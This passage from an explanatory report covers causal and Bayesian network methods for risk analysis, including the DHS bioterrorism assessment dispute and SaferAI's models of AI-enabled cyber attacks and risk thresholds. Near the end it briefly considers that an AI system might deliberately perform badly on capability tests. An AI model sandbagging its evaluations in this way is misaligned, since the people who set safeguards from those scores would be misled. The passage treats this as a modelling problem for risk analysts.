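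P(c | no audits) = 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.084

Audits appear to cut the risk from 8.4% to 2.4%. Much of that difference exists because the developers that choose audits were safer to begin with. A law requiring audits would not change anyone's race pressure, so the right calculation weights the two rows by how common each level of pressure is among all developers. This is Pearl's adjustment formula:

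P(c | do(a)) = Σᵣ P(c | a, r) P(r)

Σᵣ means "add up over every value of r", the race pressure. The formula for an observation is the same but uses P(r | a) instead of P(r). With audits imposed, the risk is 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 4.5%. With audits prevented, it is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 6.0%. Audits therefore reduce the risk by 1.5 percentage points, a quarter of the reduction the raw comparison suggests.

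Half of the developers already have audits, so a new law requiring them for all developers would lower the current risk of 5.4% by 0.9 points rather than 1.5. Eight-ninths of that reduction would come from developers under high pressure, which rarely volunteer for audits and benefit most from them.

The bias can also make audits look harmful. If developers under high pressure had the 80% adoption rate instead, perhaps because worried investors insisted on audits, the records would show a risk of 6.6% with audits and 3.6% without, although the true effect of audits would be the same as before.

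To use the formula, the analyst needs to know the race pressure, or something that captures its influence on both audits and catastrophes. If nobody has measured it, a regulator could assign audits by lottery, which actually removes the arrow from pressure to audits. Adjusting for every available variable instead can give misleading results. If audits work by getting flaws fixed, comparing only developers with the same number of remaining flaws would hide the benefit. Comparing only developers that have had an incident could create a false association through the "explaining away" effect described earlier.

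### Influence diagrams

In an influence diagram, a decision node, usually a square, lists a decision-maker's options and has no probabilities of its own. A utility node, usually a diamond, gives the value of each combination of its parents' states. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) explains that an arrow from a variable to a decision node means the decision-maker knows that variable's value when choosing, and a missing arrow means they don't.

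To find the best choice, the computer sets the decision node to each option in turn and calculates its expected utility. This treats the decision as an intervention, provided that the arrows leading out of the node are causal. With several decisions, the computer starts with the last one and works backwards, because the value of an early choice depends on what the decision-maker will do later.

A policy lever often has arrows to several nodes, as review boards do in the ASI-PATH diagrams. In the earlier network, rushed releases cause safeguard failures, which cause incidents. Suppose the regulator can require an audit. The audit lowers the probability of a rushed release from 20% to 10%. It also lowers the safeguards' failure rate from 30% to 20% after a rushed release and from 5% to 3% otherwise. Each incident costs $10 million.

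| What the audit changes | Probability of an incident | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (no audit) | 4.90% | $490,000 |
| Haste only | 3.93% | $392,500 |
| Safeguards only | 3.50% | $349,600 |
| Haste and safeguards | 2.83% | $283,300 |
| Haste and safeguards, but staff become complacent | 3.77% | $377,300 |

Adding the two separate reductions would put the risk at 2.5%, which is too low because less haste prevents some of the failures that better safeguards would also have prevented. Changing both tables in the network and then recalculating the whole chain accounts for this overlap.

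The last row adds a harmful side effect. Staff who trust the audit respond more slowly when safeguards fail, so a failure leads to an incident 60% of the time instead of 40%. This complacency reduces the audit's value from $206,700 to $112,700. An analyst who drew only the arrows for the audit's benefits could recommend an audit that costs more than it saves.

Arrows into the decision also matter, because they show what the regulator knows when it decides. In the race example, audits reduce the risk by two points under high pressure and by one point under low pressure. If an audit's cost is equivalent to 1.6 points of risk, requiring audits of everyone is a bad policy, but requiring them only under high pressure is a good one. The regulator can adopt the second policy only if it can see the race pressure before deciding. The value of information is the most it should pay to find out.

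### When the attacker switches targets

The calculations so far have assumed that a policy leaves the other tables in the network unchanged. That is reasonable when those tables describe a pump or a hurricane, but often wrong when they describe people, who may change their behavior in response to the policy.

Take an attacker who chooses target A with probability 0.6 and target B with probability 0.4. An attack on either succeeds half the time, so the overall risk is 50%. The defender then hardens A, which reduces the chance of success there to 0.1. With the same table for the attacker's choice, the risk is now

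0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.26

If the attacker notices the change and switches to B, the attack succeeds with probability 0.5. The defender has then paid for a defence that leaves the risk at 50%, although it seemed to cut it to 26%.

This error comes from a missing arrow from the defence to the attacker's choice, not from a hidden common cause, so Pearl's adjustment formula does not correct it. With the arrow added, the defender also needs the probability q that the attacker still picks A after the hardening. The risk is then 0.5 − 0.4q, which is 26% when q is 0.6 and 50% when q is zero.

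The value of q can change which defence is best. Suppose the same budget could instead reduce the success rate at both targets to 0.3, so that the risk is 30% wherever the attacker goes. Concentrating the budget on A gives a lower risk, 26%, if the attacker does not respond to the defence. Spreading the budget is better if the attacker has more than a one-in-six chance of noticing the hardening and switching targets.

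### The dispute over the bioterrorism assessment

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used fixed probabilities for attackers' choices in its 2006 Biological Threat Risk Assessment. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the assessment in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) and recommended that nobody base decisions on it until DHS had corrected its faults.

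DHS had adapted its method from nuclear safety, and credited US work on reactor risk that followed Rasmussen's 1975 study. The method used a 17-stage event tree and covered 28 biological agents. According to the National Research Council, the tree treated every event as random, including terrorists' decisions, such as the choice of target, and acts by the United States. Experts supplied the probabilities. In theory, the tree for each agent could have as many as 350 million paths, based on as few as 5,448 distinct probabilities.

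The National Research Council's committee argued that for decisions this complex, the probability that an adversary chooses a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It pointed out that the assessment's estimate of how likely terrorists were to choose an agent would stay the same even if scientists discovered that the agent was far more or less harmful than they had believed. The council also contrasted adversaries with earthquakes, which don't become more or less likely when property owners build stronger houses.

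The assessment was also almost useless for comparing policies, because DHS divided all the risks by an undisclosed constant so that the average risks of the 28 agents added up to 1. The committee pointed out that a programme that cut the expected deaths from every agent by two-thirds would not have changed any of the published results.

DHS (2008) replied that the committee had misunderstood its method. The intelligence analysts had discussed terrorists' aims and decisions before giving probabilities, so their estimates already accounted for an intelligent adversary. DHS also objected to the committee's proposed alternatives, in which the attacker always picks whatever would do the most damage. It said that even the US government could not always predict an attack's consequences after a decade of modelling them. A realistic model would need the consequences that terrorists expect, and DHS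 had no such data.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) developed this defence in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. Steven Bennett had managed the DHS assessment. They argued that a probability of attack, like that of a natural hazard, is always conditional on what the expert knows, including the protective measures in place. When a new measure is introduced, the experts should reassess the probability. Ezell and colleagues accepted that it is nearly impossible to tell whether an adversary has noticed a measure and changed plans, and suggested showing decision-makers the new estimate alongside the old one.

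This answers part of the criticism. An expert's 60% for target A may reflect careful thought about the attacker and be a good estimate of today's risk. But choosing between policies requires an estimate of how the attacker would behave under each one, including policies that don't yet exist. Experts can reassess by hand when there are two defences, but for hundreds of possible combinations they need some model of why the attacker chooses one target over another.

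In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), Cox and Gerald Brown, who had served on the committee, further objected that an attacker may read the risk assessment. Suppose experts rank five attacks by likelihood, and the attacker avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them and the bottom two because they are too difficult. The attacks ranked most likely then have no chance of happening. An attacker who is unsure what will work might instead copy the top-ranked attack, in which case a random ranking would prove as accurate as an expert one.

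Keeping the assessment secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can also do research. In Brown and Cox's main example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B 60%, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, cutting deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting deaths from either to 200,000. The attacker chooses the attack more likely to succeed. An analyst who considers only these facts will predict attack B and put all the money into defending against it.

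But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 40% chance that it won't, and the attacker then tries A instead. Light protection against both attacks is now the better choice. Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can research both attacks and prefers A if both will work. Their figures give these expected deaths:

| Defence | Attacker learns nothing | Attacker researches B | Attacker researches both |
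| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy protection against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Light protection against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

If the defender doesn't know what the attacker can find out, Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. Light protection is better by that standard, with 144,000 expected deaths in its worst case compared with 342,000 for the alternative. But if the attacker has learned nothing, light protection leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than the alternative. The method also needs a list of plausible cases, and omitting one can change the answer.

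The example shows why careful expert judgement may not be enough. The experts' figures of 30% and 60% are correct, and everyone agrees on them at the start, but the defender still chooses badly by assuming that the attacker will have the same knowledge as the defender.

### Multi-agent influence diagrams

A model must include the attacker's aims if it is to calculate the probability of an attack. The National Research Council suggested three ways to include them. The first converts the terrorist's nodes in the event tree into decisions that maximise damage. The second calculates the best investments for a defender who moves first, knowing that the attacker can see those investments, and then responds to the attack. The third uses game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, and repeats the calculation with many random estimates of the damage. The committee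 called such models conservative, because an attacker with some other aim would usually do less damage. That is reassuring for an estimate of total risk, but a model that exaggerates the attacker's skill can still lead a defender to spend money on the wrong defence.

In 2001, Daphne Koller and Brian Milch combined game theory with Bayesian networks in the multi-agent influence diagram, or MAID. Each agent in a MAID has its own decision and utility nodes, and all the agents share one network of uncertain events. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy.

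In the two-target example, suppose the defender can harden either A or B, which reduces an attack's success rate there from 0.5 to 0.1. The attacker wants the attack to succeed, and the defender wants to prevent that. If the attacker can see which target was hardened, the MAID has an arrow from the defender's decision to the attacker's. The attacker then always chooses the other target, so the risk is 50%.

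Without the arrow, the attacker has to guess. If the defender were more likely to harden A, the attacker would always choose B, and the defender would then want to harden B instead. The only stable outcome is for both to choose each target with 50% probability, which gives a risk of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 30%. The attacker's probabilities come from the solution, so no expert has to supply them.

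A single arrow thus makes a difference of 20 percentage points to the defender. The committee said that large investments in real defences are too visible to hide, but that a government may be able to conceal how well it could limit the damage after an attack. But secrecy hurts the defender if openness would have deterred the attacker. In Brown and Cox's example, an attacker who can research both options discovers 28% of the time that neither will work, and so doesn't attack.

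Game theorists usually draw such problems as a tree with a branch for every possible sequence of moves. In *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021) explain that MAIDs are often much smaller than these trees, that they make the structure of the game easier to see, and that a computer can often solve a large one far more quickly by splitting it into smaller games. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) explains that an agent's total payoff in a MAID is the sum of its utility nodes, each of which depends on only a few variables.

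The method is demanding because the modeller has to write down what every agent wants and assume that the agents know this about one another. There may also be more than one equilibrium. The committee describes firms whose security depends on the weakest among them, such as airlines that accept one another's baggage without inspecting it again. Inspection is worth investing in only if the others invest too, so there can be one equilibrium in which every airline invests and another in which none does. The model doesn't determine which will occur. Hammond and colleagues' paper is about the rules game theorists have developed for discarding implausible equilibria, but these rules don't always leave just one.

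Work on MAIDs had generally assumed that an agent randomises separately at each decision. Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* that, under that assumption, there may be no Nash equilibrium if an agent forgets what it knew or did earlier. A team that acts as a single agent is often in that position, because one member doesn't know what another has seen. Fox and colleagues restore a solution by letting agents randomise over complete plans or coordinate through a shared signal. A modeller who treats a company or a terrorist network as one agent may therefore have to use a more complicated solution.

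### Adversarial risk analysis

A defender rarely knows what the attacker wants, and the attacker may not know what the defender wants. According to *Insider threat modeling* (2019), the inventors of adversarial risk analysis wanted to avoid game theory's assumption that each side knows the other's goals. They also wanted to represent an opponent who thinks strategically, which conventional risk analysis cannot do. Their method solves the problem for the defender only. It treats the attacker's decision as an uncertain event in the defender's diagram, and the defender estimates its probability by working through the attacker's own decision problem.

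The attacker in the earlier example chooses between two targets, A and B. The defender thinks the attacker values success at A between 0 and 2.5 times as much as success at B, with every ratio in that range equally likely. If each attack has a 0.5 chance of success, the attacker picks A when the ratio is above 1, which has a probability of 0.6. The original 0.6 now follows from the defender's beliefs about the attacker's preferences.

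Now suppose the defender partly hardens A, lowering the success rate there from 0.5 to 0.3. The attacker picks A only if the ratio is above 0.5 / 0.3, or about 1.67, and the probability of this is one-third. The risk is then

⅓ × 0.3 + ⅔ × 0.5 ≈ 0.43

A model with a fixed attacker would have given a risk of 38%. If the defender hardens A to 0.1, the attacker needs a ratio above 5 to choose A. The defender considers such a ratio impossible, so the attacker always switches and the risk returns to 50%. In this example, hardening A a little is better than hardening it a lot.

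The method can also account for DHS's complaint that modeled attackers know too much. The defender can model the attacker's beliefs about success rates, which may differ from the true rates. If the attacker never hears about the hardening, the probability that they choose A stays at 60%.

Experts no longer have to say what the attacker will do, but they still have to judge what the attacker values and believes, and small changes to those assumptions can matter. If the defender had allowed ratios of up to 10, even heavy hardening would have left some attackers at A. A clever attacker will also think about the defender's plans, so the defender needs beliefs about the attacker's beliefs about the defender, and the analyst has to end this regress at some point.

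Computation is another difficulty. An attacker with ten yes-or-no choices has 1,024 possible plans. If the defender also has ten such choices, there are more than a million pairs of plans, and the analyst has to examine them for many versions of the attacker. El-Amine (2021), in *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models*, found exact solutions impractical for larger problems and used simulation to approximate them.

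Ordinary software can handle small problems. *A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples* (2021) models a defender who prepares, an attacker who then chooses how hard to attack, and the defender's response. The analyst first makes the response the only decision node and finds the best response to every combination of earlier moves. The analyst then makes the attacker's move the decision node and turns the defender's moves into chance nodes, with the best responses already in their tables. This predicts the attack that would follow each preparation, so the defender can compare preparations. The analyst uses the same network throughout and changes only which nodes are decisions.

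### Feedback over time

Two AI developers may each speed up because the other has done so. A dynamic Bayesian network can represent this without a forbidden loop by using a separate copy of each variable for each time step. An arrow runs from each developer's speed this quarter to the other's speed next quarter. These arrows all point forward in time, so following them never leads back to the starting point.

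Suppose that each developer rushes with probability 0.8 if its rival rushed in the previous quarter, and with probability 0.2 if not. Neither rushes in the first quarter. If each developer has probability p of rushing in one quarter, each has probability 0.2 + 0.6p of rushing in the next. If an agreement to share safety information makes developers less afraid of falling behind and reduces the 0.8 to 0.5, the formula becomes 0.2 + 0.3p.

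| Probability that a given developer rushes | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the agreement | 20% | 32% | 39% | 44% | 50% |
| With the agreement | 20% | 26% | 28% | 28% | 29% |

In the first quarter, the agreement has no effect, because neither developer has yet given the other a reason to respond by rushing a release. Anyone evaluating the agreement then would conclude that it had failed. In the long run, it reduces the rate of rushing by more than 20 percentage points, because preventing one developer's rushed release also prevents some of its rival's.

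The same device can represent learning. If a phishing attacker has a 10% chance of success at each of three attempts, the chance of at least one success is 27%. If the attacker learns from each failure, so that the chances rise from 10% to 20% to 30%, the chance of at least one success is 50%. A dynamic version of Pilditch's network could similarly represent developers becoming more careful the year after a near miss.

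Modellers usually limit the number of inputs by using the same tables at every step. The race needs only two probabilities, however many quarters it lasts. But reusing a table assumes that the actors' habits don't change, and the committee criticised DHS for a similar assumption. The bioterrorism assessment gave each repeat attack the same chance of success as the one before. The committee instead expected every probability in the tree to change after a first attack, as US behaviour did after September 11, 2001.

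A dynamic network also represents how developers react but not why. The 0.8 might come from records of past releases, but a new liability law could change the developers' incentives and make that figure obsolete, as hardening a target did to the attacker's 0.6. To predict the response to such a law, the modeller has to give the developers goals and decision nodes at every time step. Fox and colleagues describe how MAIDs can represent repeated games of this kind. The modeller then has to estimate each developer's aims and what it can observe in each period, in addition to the probabilities that the simpler network required.

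## From AI capability tests to expected harm and risk thresholds

AI companies mostly set their safeguards by testing what a model can do. When a model reaches a stated level of capability, the company's own policy calls for stronger protection. Such a rule gives no estimate of the harm the model would cause, so nobody can tell how much of that harm the protection prevents. SaferAI, a research organisation, has tried to supply the estimate with Bayesian networks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe its method, which calculates the expected annual harm from one kind of attack as

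attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminals each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected loss is $10 million a year. Now suppose AI raises the number of criminals by 50%, the attempts per criminal by 20%, the success rate from 5% to 8%, and the loss per success by 10%. Each change is modest, but together they more than triple the expected loss, to $31.7 million. Risk modellers call the increase from using AI "uplift".

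### Six steps from a scenario to a number

The method runs as follows:

1. Choose scenarios. Each combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. SaferAI's lists for cyber attacks allow 560 combinations, and the team narrowed these to nine.
2. Break each scenario into the four quantities above, and break the probability of success into the steps an attacker has to complete.
3. Estimate every quantity for attackers who don't use AI. This is the baseline.
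4. Pick a measurable indicator of AI capability for each quantity. So far, the indicators are benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system of a given capability.
6. Combine the answers in a Bayesian network by repeated random sampling.

How finely to divide an attack in step 2 is a matter of judgement. Narrow questions are easier to answer, but a list of named routes into a network will leave some out, while an expert who estimates whether a state-backed group will get in can draw on knowledge of many routes. Experts answering narrow questions may also picture different attacks, so that their combined answers describe no attack that could happen. Murray and colleagues stop dividing once an expert can estimate every step, and they omit steps that help an attack but aren't essential.

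For the baseline, the team uses incident records, case studies and a specialist's review. To check the reviews, it falsified three of the 12 probabilities in one model, along with the reasons given for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is reassuring about whether reviewers catch large errors, but the test covered only one reviewer, and someone who starts from a finished model may still stay too close to its numbers.

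The baseline assumes that attackers have no AI that can solve even the easiest benchmark task in the model. This is only roughly true of the period the records cover, which is mostly the two or three years before the study. In May 2024, GPT-4o could already solve 12.5% of the tasks on one of the benchmarks. If some attackers in the records had help from AI, the baseline is too high and the estimated uplift is too low.

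### From a test score to an attacker's chances

The work of linking test scores to harm began with an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). Murray and colleagues describe it as using expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from knowledgeable people, to turn scores on Cybench into risk estimates. Cybench is a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and its designers recorded how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. The study connected this one benchmark to one quantity in a risk model.

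Its data have become outdated faster than its method. In early 2025, leading models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% of Cybench. By October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the 37 tasks it attempted, and later models have surpassed it.

SaferAI has since extended the link to most of the quantities in nine models of cyber attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes this work. SaferAI also added a second benchmark, BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that earned their finders a reward. An expert might have to estimate how likely a criminal group would be to complete one step of an attack if it had full use of an AI system that could solve every task up to a given difficulty but would mostly fail at harder ones.

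Real AI systems can fail easier tasks and still solve harder ones. The best BountyBench result the team knew of came from an OpenAI system that found five flaws. SaferAI had ranked the 47 tasks by difficulty, and these five were ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which adds up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would bring the total to 120, so the team treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. The system had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks.

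The human experts had given estimates for only five of the 47 tasks, which makes the conversion even coarser. To represent current AI, Murray and colleagues used a task ranked 13th in their text and 16th in their table. If the table is right, the experts' estimates for "current" AI assume a stronger system than the conversion allows. The only easier task with estimates was the one ranked third.

Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, although the phishing model depends on it. Fabien, a commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the project, doubted that benchmark scores reveal much about the likely impact of a recent model such as Claude Mythos Preview. Fabien would rather give experts a detailed account of what the model can do and ask them to estimate the total damage. SaferAI replied that the mapping from two benchmarks was probably the main limitation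 of its approach, and that it was adding other evidence, such as incident records and more realistic tests.

### Why SaferAI chose a network

In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues compare several ways of combining the estimates:

| Method | Advantage | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fault, event and attack trees | Easy to read and to calculate | Weak on feedback, shared causes and uncertain inputs |
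| Attack graphs, which map an attacker's possible paths | Follow an attacker through many steps | Unwieldy when large, and often assume independence |
| Markov models, in which a system moves between states with set probabilities | Represent change over time | Need many states and inputs that people have rarely observed |
| Imprecise probabilities | Let an expert give a range of probabilities | Hard to compute |

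They chose a Bayesian network because it can represent dependence, combine data with judgement, and carry uncertainty through to the result, and is nearly as readable as a tree. They did not model change over time because they were looking only one year ahead and had little data. They kept small trees as parts of the network.

The cyber networks use little of this freedom. An attack succeeds only if every step succeeds. If a step has alternative methods, the team uses an OR gate when the attacker can try them all, and a "choice" gate when the attacker must choose one. With two independent methods that each work half the time, the step succeeds 75% of the time under the OR gate and 50% under the choice gate. Modellers often add a "leak", a small probability that an event happens by a route they haven't thought of. SaferAI set it to zero for simplicity.

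For each step, the experts estimate the probability of success given success at the previous step. Murray and colleagues treat this as equivalent to conditioning on all the earlier steps, but that holds only if an attacker can't complete a step without completing all the earlier ones. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each of three steps 90% of the time, while the others succeed 30% of the time. Overall, 37.8% of attacks succeed. An expert who takes "the previous step succeeded" to mean that all the earlier steps succeeded will estimate 60%, 75% and 84%, which multiply to the right answer. An expert who considers only the previous step will estimate 75% for the last step as well, which gives 33.8%.

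This shortcut also means that the network can't be used to reason backwards, by calculating the probability that an attacker succeeded at one step given success at another. The ability to do this is one of the main attractions of a Bayesian network. The network does give the overall probability of a successful attack, which was what the team wanted, but a fault tree with random sampling could do much the same.

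### The nine cyber models

The nine scenarios range from amateur fraud to espionage by a leading state. For each, the team compared the baseline with the best AI available in October 2025 and with a hypothetical system that solves all the benchmark tasks used in the models.

| Attacker | Attack | Expected loss with 2025 AI, compared with the baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amateur | Phishing and invoice fraud | Higher, with the largest rise of the nine |
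| Very small criminal group | Data theft and extortion | Higher |
| Very small criminal group | Theft of login details for resale | Higher |
| Organised criminals | Overloading a company's online services | Higher |
| Organised criminals | Ransomware against small and medium companies | Higher |
| Organised criminals | Ransomware against large companies | Lower |
| Leading cyber institution | Disruption of a regional electricity supplier | Higher |
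| Leading cyber institution | Disruption of a major electricity supplier | Higher |
| Top unit of a leading state | Espionage against a weapons manufacturer | Lower |

Murray and colleagues call the sizes of these changes illustrative and advise against using them for decisions. They rest on little input from human experts. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to estimate the uplift in one scenario, ransomware against small and medium companies. A language model simulating five experts supplied the uplift estimates for the other eight scenarios, and one human specialist checked them for implausible values.

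The nine experts worked in two rounds with a discussion in between. For each of 50 combinations of quantity and AI capability, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, this one scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. Even so, one expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure a third as large, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI. Experts tended to report wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, but the correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38. Some experts were therefore much better than others at allowing for the chance that they were wrong.

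The experts' estimates produced a distribution of losses so lopsided that more than three-quarters of the simulated results were below the mean. A few runs with very large losses account for much of the expected harm. SaferAI's online summary reports medians for this scenario, while the full report compares means. The median and mean could fall on different sides of a threshold.

The team measures how much each of the four quantities contributes to the change in risk by taking logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. If AI doubled the number of attackers and tripled the success rate, risk would rise sixfold. The number of attackers would account for log 2 / log 6, or 39%, of that increase, and the success rate for the other 61%. No quantity was consistently the largest contributor across the nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest. More skilled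 attackers didn't consistently gain more or less than amateurs.

The human-estimated scenario also suggests that the obstacles to an attack may change as AI improves. Without AI, attackers fail more often at gaining extra permissions on a system than at moving from one machine to another, but with 2025 AI the order is reversed. If the estimates are accurate, a defender could use this result to decide what to protect next.

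For the two scenarios in which AI lowers the expected loss, the language model's stated reasons were that current AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But the team also noticed that the language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the mean by itself. For quantities such as damage, SaferAI calculates the mean as (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6. Suppose an invented baseline has a lowest value of 10, a best guess of 20 and a highest value of 200, which gives a mean of 48. If the estimate with AI is 15, 22 and 35, the mean is 23. The best guess has risen by 10%, but the mean has fallen by more than half. Some of the reported fall in risk may therefore come from the narrower, more symmetrical ranges rather than from any effect of AI.

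Several of the limitations the team lists would bias the results in a known direction. The models assume that defenders don't improve their protection and that attackers can get around all the safeguards on an AI system, and both assumptions tend to make the risk look too high. The models also leave out new kinds of attack, which makes the risk look too low. An attack that nobody carries out today has a baseline of zero, so multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero.

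Other problems could bias the results either way. Attackers rarely publish their failures, so success rates are hard to find. Each modelled step either succeeds completely or fails, although a real attacker may partly succeed. The nine scenarios don't add up to the total risk from cyber attacks, which a company would want to know when deciding whether to release a model. SaferAI hasn't yet compared its predictions with records of real incidents.

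Other researchers have begun to model rarer attacks in more depth. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2025) consider programs that spread by themselves and destroy data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did. They use historical cases and a pilot survey, and divide the risk into what attackers can do, what attackers are willing to do, and the damage that follows. They say that few published models explain how AI's cyber capabilities might cause harm.

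### When the quantities move together

SaferAI describes the independence of its inputs as a limiting assumption. Dependence can change the expected harm, just as it changed the chance that two safeguards both fail. Suppose AI multiplies both the number of attackers and the damage per success, and that each multiplier is equally likely to be 1 or 3. Each has a mean of 2. If they are independent, the mean of their product is 2 × 2 = 4. If they are always equal, the product is 1 half the time and 9 the other half, so its mean is 5. The general rule is

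E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

where E is the mean and Cov, the covariance, measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Here it equals 1. If one multiplier were always 3 when the other was 1, the covariance would be −1 and the mean product would be 3.

The gap widens as the model includes more multipliers. Four such multipliers have a mean product of 16 if they are independent and 41 if they move together.

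SaferAI captures one source of dependence by taking all the inputs in each simulated run from the same expert, so an expert who is generally pessimistic about AI stays pessimistic throughout the run. For example, if one expert gives 1 for both multipliers and another gives 3 for both, the product of the multipliers has a mean of 5, which is correct for their combined views. Mixing their answers would produce a mean of 4.

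This doesn't cover dependence between events in the world. Murray and colleagues point out that more people would attempt an attack if it became more likely to succeed, but their networks have no arrow for this. Fabien raised the same problem and added that heavy losses would lead companies to improve their defences, which would have the opposite effect. He argued that a model without such effects can be badly wrong even if experts agree on every input, because that agreement hides their disagreement about how the inputs fit together.

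SaferAI accepted the point about independence. Its researchers said they could link the inputs with copulas, functions that specify how quantities vary together without changing the distribution of each. But experts would also have to estimate the strength of each link, and poor estimates might make the model worse. Adding a common parent to the network, such as the profitability of an attack, would be easier to explain to an expert, though it also requires numerical estimates.

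The most influential common cause may be the quality of the capability tests. A test can understate what an AI system can do because the testers didn't try hard enough or because the system deliberately performed badly. Every quantity linked to that test would then be too low in every scenario. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of such an understatement would matter more than any other input if they added it to the networks.

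### Thresholds for acceptable risk

A risk threshold is a stated level of risk that triggers a required response when crossed. Some industries have numerical thresholds. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once per billion flight hours. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for reactor core damage is a one in 10,000 chance per reactor per year.

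AI companies' thresholds are voluntary and mostly concern capabilities. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed companies' published policies on cyber attacks. Microsoft's threshold for high risk was "meaningful uplift" to attackers with low to medium skill. The start-up Magic came closer to a measurable quantity, since one of its conditions was that the model makes certain attacks at least ten times cheaper for an expert. Meta started from outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from automated scams, and worked back to the capabilities that would make them possible.

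Laws and codes don't set a maximum probability of harm from AI either, or require a Bayesian network. According to Murray and colleagues, the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice emphasises systematic modelling of potential harms. Its list of systemic risks covers weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. California's SB 53 sets a threshold for the severity of a harm, not its probability. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), voluntary guidance from an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, recommends describing attacks as sequences of steps, using established cybersecurity frameworks, and updating these descriptions regularly.

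Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to be quantitative, so that people can tell when a model is approaching one. They propose to calculate the risk with a Bayesian network that combines capability tests, attempts by specialists to make the model misbehave, and evidence about real attackers. They illustrate the approach with a case study of phishing, where AI can make messages more convincing, tailor them to their targets and send more of them, but can also help defenders. They don't propose a single definitive threshold. SaferAI's nine networks, by contrast, have numbers for all their inputs.

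In an invented example, a company will release a model only if the probability that it contributes to a cyber disaster within a year is below 5%. The company thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has a dangerous capability. The probability of a disaster is 15% if the model has the capability and 1% if it doesn't. A test detects the capability 90% of the time when it is present and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when it is absent.

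| Situation | Probability of the capability | Probability of a disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the test | 20% | 3.8% |
| The test finds nothing | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| The test detects the capability | 69% | 10.7% |
| The same, with safeguards that cut the 15% to 6% | 69% | 4.5% |

A threshold based only on capability would give the same answer in the last two rows. With the network, the company can see whether the safeguards are sufficient, and here they bring the risk back below 5%.

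The example also shows how such a threshold could fail. If the company had entered 6% instead of 15% at the start, it would have reached the same 4.5% without any safeguards. SaferAI objects to verbal thresholds because companies can easily reinterpret them when they become inconvenient. A company can also revise a number, though an outside reviewer can see the change and ask for evidence.

SaferAI's scenario method estimates how much annual harm one kind of attack would cause if attackers had AI of a given capability. Jackson and colleagues propose a way to judge whether everything known about an AI system puts the risk above an agreed limit. SaferAI's results could inform that judgement. Murray and colleagues suggest working out how a scenario relates to the wider category it represents, and scaling the threshold to match. For example, if ransomware against small companies made up a tenth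 of all cyber losses, a $1 billion limit on the total would mean a $100 million limit for that ransomware. But this requires knowing the proportion and checking that it stays the same as AI improves.

The two calculations may also use different measures of harm. A certain loss of $100 million a year and a 1% annual chance of losing $10 billion have the same expected value, but only the second could breach a limit on the probability of losing over $1 billion in a year. The methodology paper's summary includes claims of the form "X% probability of more than $Y in annual damages". However, the random sampling represents experts' uncertainty about the average loss and omits variation from year to year. If experts knew every input exactly for the 1% chance of losing $10 billion, every run would give an average of $100 million, and the simulation would show no chance of exceeding $1 billion. Murray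 and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately, and a regulator would need this before using these networks to limit the chance of a catastrophe.

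## Why the numbers are hard to get

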